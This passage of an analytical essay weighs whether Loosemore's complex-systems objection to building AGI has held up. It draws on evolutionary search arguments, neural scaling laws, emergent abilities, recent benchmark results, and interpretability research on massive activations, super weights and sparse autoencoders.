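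He adds a check that needs no complexity theory. Nothing in the proof refers to people, so anyone can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The same proof would then show that learning to label those photographs was intractable. It would even apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

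The obvious way to repair the argument is to claim that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as any other behaviour. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including an encryption procedure. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written working, which could make the procedure much easier to learn. If the data leaves out the working and the secret key, the task is hopeless, but nobody needs an AI that can do it. He also doubts that people often carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than known ones for which computer code already exists.

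His objection defeats this proof but, as he acknowledges, doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. A better proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. This bias can help a method succeed where blind search fails. For example, neural networks succeeded in classifying ImageNet because their structure suits natural images. Juillé and Pollack similarly observed, in work on evolved automata, that a learning system's performance depends heavily on the knowledge its designer builds in.

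### Evolution as a search for minds

Evolution produced human minds without a designer, which seems to show that the search is feasible. Squark argued otherwise in the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*. The post suggests that an AGI could run efficiently once built, but that the difficulty of finding its program grows exponentially with the program's length.

Squark expressed this with Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which includes running time. The Levin complexity of a piece of code is the smallest total, among all programs that could produce it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. If the code for an AGI had a Levin complexity of 1,000 bits, a 200-bit search program would need at least 2⁸⁰⁰ steps to find it. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that the code for an AGI has a high Levin complexity, and Squark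 presented that claim as a guess. The bound is also much weaker for a builder who has data. A training program that includes a library of human writing is billions of bits long, so the bound sets no minimum on its running time.

One commenter also objected that a builder needs only a good enough program, not the most intelligent one of a given length. Squark agreed that even exponential growth might leave human-level AI within reach, since that depends on the actual numbers.

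If the search is so hard, evolution's success needs an explanation, and Squark proposed luck. In a large enough universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and observers exist only on the planets where it happened. On this view, a "hard" part of the mind appeared by a fluke, and ordinary natural selection then improved an "easy" part around it. People could not expect to repeat the fluke, so they would have to copy the hard part from the brain. Loosemore preferred a similar option, though he argued from a different kind of complexity.

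A rough count shows that evolution can't have found minds by blind search alone, unless it was very lucky. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. Even if each cell counted as a separate trial, that would be at most about 2¹³³ trials, enough to expect success only if the target takes 133 bits or fewer to specify. The human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each. Much of that may be irrelevant to the brain, but it is hard to believe that the relevant part fits into 133 bits. Evolution must have found most of it gradually, as it did the rule that compared patches.

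The count allows for one or two lucky steps among many gradual ones. We can't infer from our own existence how lucky they were, because we would observe a success on our planet whatever the odds had been. Octopuses and some birds provide better evidence. They are fairly intelligent, their last common ancestors with us probably were not, and people would be here to study the question even if these animals had never evolved. As one commenter observed, an improbable step could therefore have occurred only in a narrow range of abilities. Such a step is still possible, since no octopus has human-level intelligence.

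Another commenter noted that, however the human brain first arose, embryos now reliably build one from a few tens of thousands of genes. AI developers could study that process even if the brain's origin was a fluke. If the brain evolved mostly through gradual steps, developers who can measure partial success may be able to follow a similar path with less computation than evolution used, because natural selection favours traits that produce more surviving offspring and improves intelligence only where it helps do so.

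## What scaling neural networks has delivered

Developers of large language models can measure partial success by checking how well a network predicts the next piece of text. For years, they have improved these predictions mainly by training larger networks on more text. Loosemore had argued that more hardware would never supply a mechanism that a design lacked. Whether the results count against his argument depends on what the extra hardware was doing.

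### Two meanings of scaling

Scaling can mean running the same program on more hardware. A brute-force chess program searches more positions on a faster machine, but its instructions stay the same.

Using more hardware can also mean training a larger neural network on more data. Developers design the network and write the training program, but gradient descent sets the parameters, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Networks of different sizes end up with different parameters and therefore different mechanisms. The extra hardware allows a larger search for parameters.

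Loosemore's argument was about running a fixed design on more hardware. In 2008 he also dismissed the hope that a builder could keep adjusting the parameters of a tidy design until it worked. But he was picturing units with precise meanings. A neural network starts with random parameters and no assigned meanings, so adjusting the parameters can produce mechanisms nobody had in mind. His warning about early decisions still applies, because the layout of the network and the choice of what it should predict limit which mechanisms training can produce.

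*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes a related distinction. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts take on structure from a complex environment through evolution, learning or training, as in brains, economies and language models. The Game of Life is an example of knowledge-out emergence, so it is a doubtful guide to trained systems, where training adjusts each part towards a desired result. But the distinction doesn't make trained systems easy to analyse, since economies also show knowledge-in emergence and nobody can derive their behaviour from the habits of shoppers.

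### Predicting the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With enough data, the loss was close to (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's shape mattered much less. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, though by the same formula it takes about 1.5 times as many parameters to close that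 gap. Still, such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on a few odd details, at least for prediction.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that includes D, the number of training tokens:

```
L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and limited training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original constants were inaccurate, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, and re-estimated them as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to Gopher and Chinchilla, two models that took about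 the same amount of computation to train.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Ideal loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing budget to make the network 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, and that Gopher was therefore much too big for its data. To test this, they trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. By the formula, its typical probability for the correct token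 was only 13.9%, compared with Gopher's 13.5%, so a tiny improvement in loss can accompany a large improvement in what a model can do.

To halve both of Chinchilla's penalties, a developer would need about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or roughly 49 times the computation. That is a large increase, but the developer can calculate it beforehand, as with any other problem of computational complexity.

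Hoffmann and colleagues assumed the law's general form and fitted these constants to more than 400 trained networks. No one derived them from the rules that govern a network's parts. A scaling law is thus close to what Loosemore meant by a global regularity without an analytic explanation, but engineers still used it to design a better model. They didn't need a derivation because they could measure the regularity on small networks and extend it to large ones.

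Later work has mostly supported the advice and found limits to the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a computing budget C is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the ratio hardly changes as budgets grow. With the corrected constants, it is about 20. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits its original data well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 formulas. When the combined formula and Chinchilla's were both fitted to a limited selection from one set of runs, the combined formula's error on the furthest extrapolation was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. When they were fitted to the full set, its error was only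 slightly smaller.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even when a model's loss is predictable, some of its skills may not be. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

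Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. An answer to a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right independently, accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95% per digit would give scores of about 1%, 8% and 81%, very close to the reported ones. Accuracy per digit improves steadily over a nearly thirtyfold increase in model size, but the score for whole sums stays near zero and then rises sharply.

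This explains the addition example well, but probably not every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares scores on two sets of exam questions with the loss instead of the number of parameters. Performance improved markedly only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, even on a smooth measure, the probability that the model gives to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length, changed abruptly together, and presents this as a sign of real internal reorganisation. The choice of measure also depends on what someone wants to know. In accounting, for example, a sum with three correct digits out of four is useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score has to be interpreted by what counts as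 mastering the task.

Suddenness is a poor test of Loosemore's claim, because a behaviour can improve smoothly and still be impossible to derive from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues also think that a jump in a score is not enough to show emergence. They would look for a simpler description of the network's internal workings that predicts its behaviour without the details, much as rule 128 predicts the black regions of rule 146. They found suggestive but incomplete evidence of such descriptions in language models.

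### Forecasting a particular skill

Developers need to know whether they can predict from small models what a larger one will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on the relationship between loss and task scores. The scores fitted a simple linear trend closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

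Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions for versions of two Llama-2 models, based on training computation and the length of the text supplied with each question. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that a model's accuracy often follows a simple law when researchers hold the training method fixed, but that the law frequently fails for models that different teams have trained in different ways.

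Performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse, so no single family of formulas fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains another neural network to make the forecasts. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Such forecasts can help developers plan, but a forecast from one opaque network about another is not the derivation that Loosemore said was missing. The result shows that people can sometimes predict global behaviour without understanding where it comes from, provided they have plenty of earlier systems to learn from. Forecasting a skill that no earlier system has shown is much harder.

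### A simulated ceiling

In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) used the language of complex systems to argue that scaling may stop working. They proposed that an AI system might stop improving, or become unstable, once its complexity passes a critical threshold. They supported the idea with simulations that did not involve training a network.

Each simulated "AI system" was a list of 2, 5, 10 or 20 test scores, which started between 0 and 0.7 and drifted upwards by small random amounts. The system's complexity was the average of its scores. When the average reached 0.8, the program replaced the upward drift with random noise, which made the scores erratic. A detection method identified the change within ten steps in 63% of new simulations with 2 scores and in 96% of those with 20.

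The simulations showed instability because the programmers had built it in. Susnjak and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.8 as arbitrary and not derived from data. Equating complexity with test scores is also a mistake, because harder tests would lower a model's average without changing anything inside the model. The simulations show how someone might detect a collapse, but they are not evidence that one will occur.

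According to the paper's discussion, language models are more likely to level off than to cross such a threshold. Some of its reasons are substantial, such as the limited supply of good text. Its argument that a language model can't put more effort into harder problems because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token is outdated, since newer reasoning models can write out more working before they answer. In the journal version of *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) tested further detection methods and pointed to the uneven abilities of real models as an illustration. This unevenness is well known, but it doesn't imply that models will level off.

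### Fifty years of stalled progress, and then 2026

The fifty-year stall in progress that Loosemore cited in 2008 as a sign of his problem has ended. Developers have spent years scaling up and refining one general approach, and the same models now write software, answer exam questions and make progress in unfamiliar games.

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of each environment by acting in it. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working context. The difference between the two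 September scores came entirely from the code around the model, so some of the improvement since March came from something other than a larger network.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the figure was about 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives a figure of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

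In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply that test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On a newer test with harder problems and private code, leading models at first scored only about 23%.

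This is a good reason to distrust that test, although memorised solutions make a model's score too high and wrongly rejected solutions make it too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing, but they expect tests on unseen problems to expose machines' inability to cope with novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to such a test, and scores on it rose sharply within six months. That rise isn't a perfect answer to Landgrebe and Smith, because developers could have prepared for the general type of game in that time.

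How much the progress from scaling should count against Loosemore depends on whether his prediction covers it. Suppose, with invented figures, that progress like this had a 10% chance if he was right and a 50% chance if AI was merely hard. Seeing it would divide the odds in his favour by five. The person who gave him a little under a one in four chance of being right after the years of disappointment would now give him about one in seventeen. But his prediction was about people who try to reason from the behaviour they want to the mechanisms that produce it. If training a network is a different method, his prediction doesn't cover it, and the odds should stay roughly where they were.

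### Refuted, borne out or still open

The argument that progress has refuted the complex systems problem starts from the fact that developers scaled up a general learning method, which was not one of the three options Loosemore gave builders. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³, or 2⁷⁹, operations. Even at one operation per candidate, a blind search with that budget could try only 2⁷⁹ candidates, enough to find a mechanism that takes 79 bits to specify. Training determined the values of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Many different settings would presumably have worked, but it is hard to believe that 79 bits would be enough to specify one. On this argument, the obstacle was real for blind search and largely disappeared once builders had a gradient to follow.

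The developers had help from human minds, which weakens the argument. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language might work as a kind of programming language, in which case training on enormous amounts of text may have implicitly programmed the models. Developers would then have copied human cognition, as Loosemore recommended, but from what people write rather than from how they think. Size also doesn't account for all the progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models, which add reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the main training and a search while the model is answering.

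The same history could also support Loosemore's claim that nobody could deduce the mechanisms of intelligence from the behaviour they wanted. Nobody did, and progress came when developers stopped trying and let training find the mechanisms. The 400 networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, with systematic changes in size and data, even resemble the experiments Loosemore recommended in 2007. Landgrebe's comparison of network design to alchemy also fits this account.

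That is a fair defence of his claim about deduction, but it removes much of the reason for alarm, since gradient descent could not work if a mechanism's form had no relationship to what it does. He also expected researchers to fail if they followed the usual approach of starting with something that works in a narrow setting and extending it. Developers of language models took much the same approach when they used results from small networks to plan large ones. The defence is strongest if trained networks turn out to depend on parts that no one can understand, and researchers have to examine the networks' internals to find out whether they do.

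Others think the question is still open, because they don't think anyone has built a generally intelligent machine. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but they would call a system intelligent only if it solved many kinds of problems quickly and efficiently by reusing a few compact ideas. They see no proof yet that language models do this. Their standard is stricter than the usual definition of AGI, which concerns what tasks a system can do, not how elegantly. Their more useful point for builders is that nobody has a theory of which tasks a network can learn through size alone and which need a change in how it is organised.

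Landgrebe and Smith still hold that AGI is impossible, and base their case on non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The players' average wealth grows by 5% a round, but almost every player eventually goes broke, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by only 0.9. They argue that success on past data similarly doesn't guarantee success in a changing world.

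A learned system can do well when conditions change, even without a guarantee that it will. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data. The loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step with the loss on familiar text. The test covered only modest changes in the data, but the result is the opposite of what we would see if learning stopped being useful as soon as conditions changed.

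Landgrebe and Smith also now say their claim is that nobody can obtain the right model of a complex system, not that the system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. This brings them much closer to Loosemore, since the dispute is then about whether people can find a suitable program, and training is a way of finding programs.

The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. Loosemore's standard, running unaided for a lifetime, was higher than any current test. A working life is about 80,000 hours, or 5,000 times the task length at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

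## Whether the parts without clear meaning are necessary

Researchers can now test Loosemore's concept-builder story by removing parts without clear meaning from a trained language model and measuring the effect. None of the researchers discussed here was testing Loosemore's claim, so applying their results to it is this report's inference.

Removing a part from a finished network does not directly test whether a network could be built without that part. An arch falls if someone removes its keystone, but a flat beam can span a river without one. Loosemore's warning was about building a tidy mind from the start, which is a different experiment from removing parts afterward.

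### Four activations and one weight

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer reads these lists and adds something to them. The numbers in the lists, called activations, change with the text, unlike the network's weights, which are most of its parameters.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations are massive. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, a typical activation was about 0.2 and the largest was more than 2,000. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in that layer, of which at most four were massive. These always appeared at the same two places in each token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. The topic of the text made hardly any difference.

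When the team set these four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Setting four ordinary activations to zero did not lower accuracy. When the team instead set the massive activations to their average values over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations to work, but they carry almost no information about the text it is processing.

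In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues traced the massive activations back to individual weights, which they called super weights. Each model they examined had between one and six. The table shows what happened when they altered Llama-7B, an earlier model of the same size. Perplexity, another way to express the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

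| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Remove the super weight but restore the massive activation | 50.09% | 721 |

The super weight is one of the model's 7 billion parameters, and it isn't the largest. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

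This looks very like the meaningless parameters that Loosemore compared to glue. A later experiment also fits his idea that such parts work only in balance with the rest. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, retrained only the 4,096 largest weights of a model with about a billion. Its accuracy on school science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen weights in one type of layer raised accuracy to 64%. (Most of the 4,096 were presumably just large, since true super weights are so rare.)

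The collapse may not happen in every model. Subramanian and colleagues reproduced it in all five models where they used locations published by Yu and colleagues. In five others, they removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. They may have missed the super weights, since Llama-7B's is not its largest weight. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for whole channels, where a channel is the same place in every token's list. Removing the largest channel left LLaDA-8B repeating itself, but only slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems. The two models are about the same size, so a capable network doesn't have to depend on one channel.

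### What the massive activations do

The best-supported explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 100%. A head that links verbs to their subjects has no relevant token to attend to most of the time, but its shares must still add up to 100%. In most trained models, a large part of that attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

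A massive activation makes the first token suitable for this because of a step called normalisation, which rescales each list to a standard length before a layer reads it. Suppose that the lists have only four numbers and the standard length is 2. Here are two different tokens that share a massive activation:

```
before normalisation        after normalisation
(1000,  3, -2,  1)          (2.000,  0.006, -0.004, 0.002)
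(1000, -4,  1,  5)          (2.000, -0.008,  0.002, 0.010)
```

The massive activation takes up nearly all the available length, so the other numbers shrink almost to zero and the two tokens become practically identical. Attention heads can then learn to recognise this pattern, and the values they retrieve from it are nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the massive activation works as a bias, a fixed amount that the network adds regardless of the input.

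Later work examined how the activations arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks (a block is half a layer) write the massive values into the list. The values then persist until a few late blocks cancel them by adding their opposites. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary set off this process when placed first in a text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single input channel, whose position is fixed for each model. The massive activations appear when that channel's value exceeds a certain level.

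Researchers still disagree about why training produces massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that they stabilise training. Because so many heads attend to the sink token, it receives unusually strong gradients, and a large activation weakens those gradients as they pass back through normalisation. This explanation is compatible with the one based on attention, and massive activations would serve a function under either.

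Neither account explains everything a super weight does. Restoring the massive activation recovered only a little over 40% of the accuracy that Llama-7B had lost. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that in one case, further training after compression returned LLaMA2-7B's super weight almost exactly to its original value, but this alone did not recover the layer's activations. A layer with no super weight behaved in much the same way, so the sensitivity was not confined to a single unusual weight.

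### Networks built without them

If massive activations mainly give attention heads a way to do nothing, a designer can give them another way. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this with a small GPT-2 model by giving each head an extra place to put its attention that did not belong to any token. The model performed as well as an ordinary one and developed no massive activations.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a different solution on a model with 15 billion parameters. They added gates that multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token. When a head has nothing useful to contribute, the gates can reduce its output almost to zero, whichever tokens it attended to.

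| | Standard model | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |
| Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.761 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 58.79% | 60.82% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.92% | 55.27% |

These gates added 201 million parameters, but size does not explain the improvement. A simpler version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million and reached a perplexity of 5.792, whereas enlarging the standard model by 400 million parameters lowered its perplexity only to 5.964. The gates also let each head compute a wider range of functions, which probably accounts for much of the gain. A good model can therefore do without large activations of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show that they were harmful.

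Other design changes have much the same effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. One version reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Its perplexity was 10.0 instead of 10.1, and attention sinks remained almost as common. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers replaced the standard training algorithm.

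There is also some evidence that models do need outliers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave small models two separate lists of numbers for each token, one for intermediate work and a protected one for the answer. If outliers arise only because one list has to serve both purposes, the protected list should have stayed free of them, but it developed an outlier that was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. Vemula concluded that models need the feature and will rebuild it wherever they read out their answer. However, Vemula also trained a model with an extra normalisation step in its attention heads. Its ratio was only 0.13, yet it predicted text about as well as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an outlier on the first token is necessary.

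*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It proves that a network with standard attention must develop a sink to perform one type of task, in which it has to do nothing until a trigger appears. A network can do the same task without a sink if its shares of attention don't have to add up to 100%. The model needs some way to do nothing, but whether it uses an attention sink for this depends on the rest of the design.

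For this one mechanism, Loosemore's prediction about building fails. Engineers replaced an odd part with a tidy one, and the new model worked at least as well. He was right that nobody would have thought of the odd part in advance. Researchers found it by examining networks that already worked, and then came to understand it well enough to replace it. This fits the programme of experiments he recommended in 2007, but it is evidence against his claim that a builder can only try every possible mechanism in turn. He could reply that a gated model still contains billions of weights that nobody understands, so replacing one odd part does not show that all the odd parts of a mind could be replaced.

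### Rewriting a network in readable parts

A closer match to Loosemore's engineer is someone who tries to replace everything at some point in a network with parts that have clear meanings. Single activations are usually unsuitable, because each contributes to many unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. They try to name each feature by looking at the texts where it is active. One might respond to French, for example, and another to legal contracts.

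Running the model on the rebuilt list shows how much the error matters. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. If the scaling formula fitted to Chinchilla's data applies, the avoidable part of the loss grew by about half. This decline is serious, but far smaller than the collapse caused by removing a super weight.

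Other scoring methods make autoencoders look much better. Researchers had often reported how much less an autoencoder raises the loss than deleting the activations altogether. If a model has a loss of 2, deletion raises it to 10, and the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.4, the autoencoder avoids 95% of the increase. But by the same scaling formula, a model trained with less than a five-hundredth of the original's computation would reach a loss of 2.4. The test on GPT-4 also covers only one point in the network, and nobody has checked by hand that all 16 million features have a clear meaning.

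Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing went further by replacing the feed-forward part of every layer, which does much of a transformer's computation outside attention. The resulting "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt closely, the researchers added the replacement's errors back and copied the attention patterns from the original. The version that reproduces the original exactly therefore includes these errors, which are unexplained.

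A score of one half could result from small errors in many layers, even if the replacements left out nothing necessary. If each of 18 layers independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, the whole model would preserve it only 48% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how small errors can add up. Because the replacements introduce errors, they differ from an exact coarse-graining of a cellular automaton, which leaves out detail but never makes a wrong prediction.

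A better test of Loosemore's claim is to build a readable network from the start, which OpenAI has tried. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. When the researchers disabled only a circuit, performance on its task fell sharply, so the network does use those parts.

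*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this to single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in dense models. But OpenAI researchers estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability.

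On this evidence, giving a model's parts clear meanings increases the computation needed to train it, but does not cause the outright failure that Loosemore expected. Builders can measure the increase and might reduce it. But a developer who had to spend 1,000 times as much to train a leading model could not afford to, so a problem of system complexity would have become one of computational complexity. The models in this evidence are also far smaller than the leading ones, and no one knows whether the ratio would grow or shrink with size. Their circuits also came from training, as usual, rather than from anyone's deduction.

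### Limits of the tools or a property of the network

Every one of these methods leaves part of the network unexplained, possibly because present tools are too crude. A dictionary of 16 million features may lack entries for rare things, such as the names of small villages, and a sum of features may be the wrong form for some of what a network computes. If so, the unexplained parts would be like the rest of the network and better methods would gradually explain them, which would make the network extremely complicated but not complex in Loosemore's sense.

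The parts without clear meaning may instead be inherent in how such systems work. Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, argues that neural networks are opaque for much the same reason that brains are, and that opacity is an emergent feature of a complex system. Schoeman's two criteria for emergence are that people struggle to give a satisfying scientific explanation and that the properties of the whole are not simply the sum of those of the parts.

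Super weights clearly meet the second criterion, since removing one did far more damage than removing 7,000 other weights of similar or larger size. Yet researchers have explained a good deal about them, so a part can have an effect far out of proportion to its size and still be understandable. The difficulty criterion can't distinguish between the two readings, because people would have the same difficulty if their tools were merely poor.

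Researchers could get better evidence by tracking how the unexplained part changes as the tools improve. If larger dictionaries and better methods took the altered GPT-4 from 10% of the original's effective computation to 50% and then 90%, the limit would have been in the tools. The same would be true if weight-sparse models matched dense ones using only a few times the computation. The evidence would favor Loosemore's reading if the improvement stopped well short of the original, if quite different methods all left the same part unexplained, and if putting that part back restored the lost ability. Researchers would also need to add random errors of the same size to the original network. If these did equal damage, the network would be sensitive to inaccuracy in general, and the unexplained part would not be special.

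Nobody has run this full set of tests on a leading model. The history of massive activations favours the first reading, because researchers built good models without them little more than a year after discovering them. But that case may be unrepresentative, because an activation 10,000 times the usual size is easy to notice. If the parts without clear meaning are millions of small adjustments spread across a network's weights, researchers would find them much harder to isolate and would learn almost nothing from removing any one of them.
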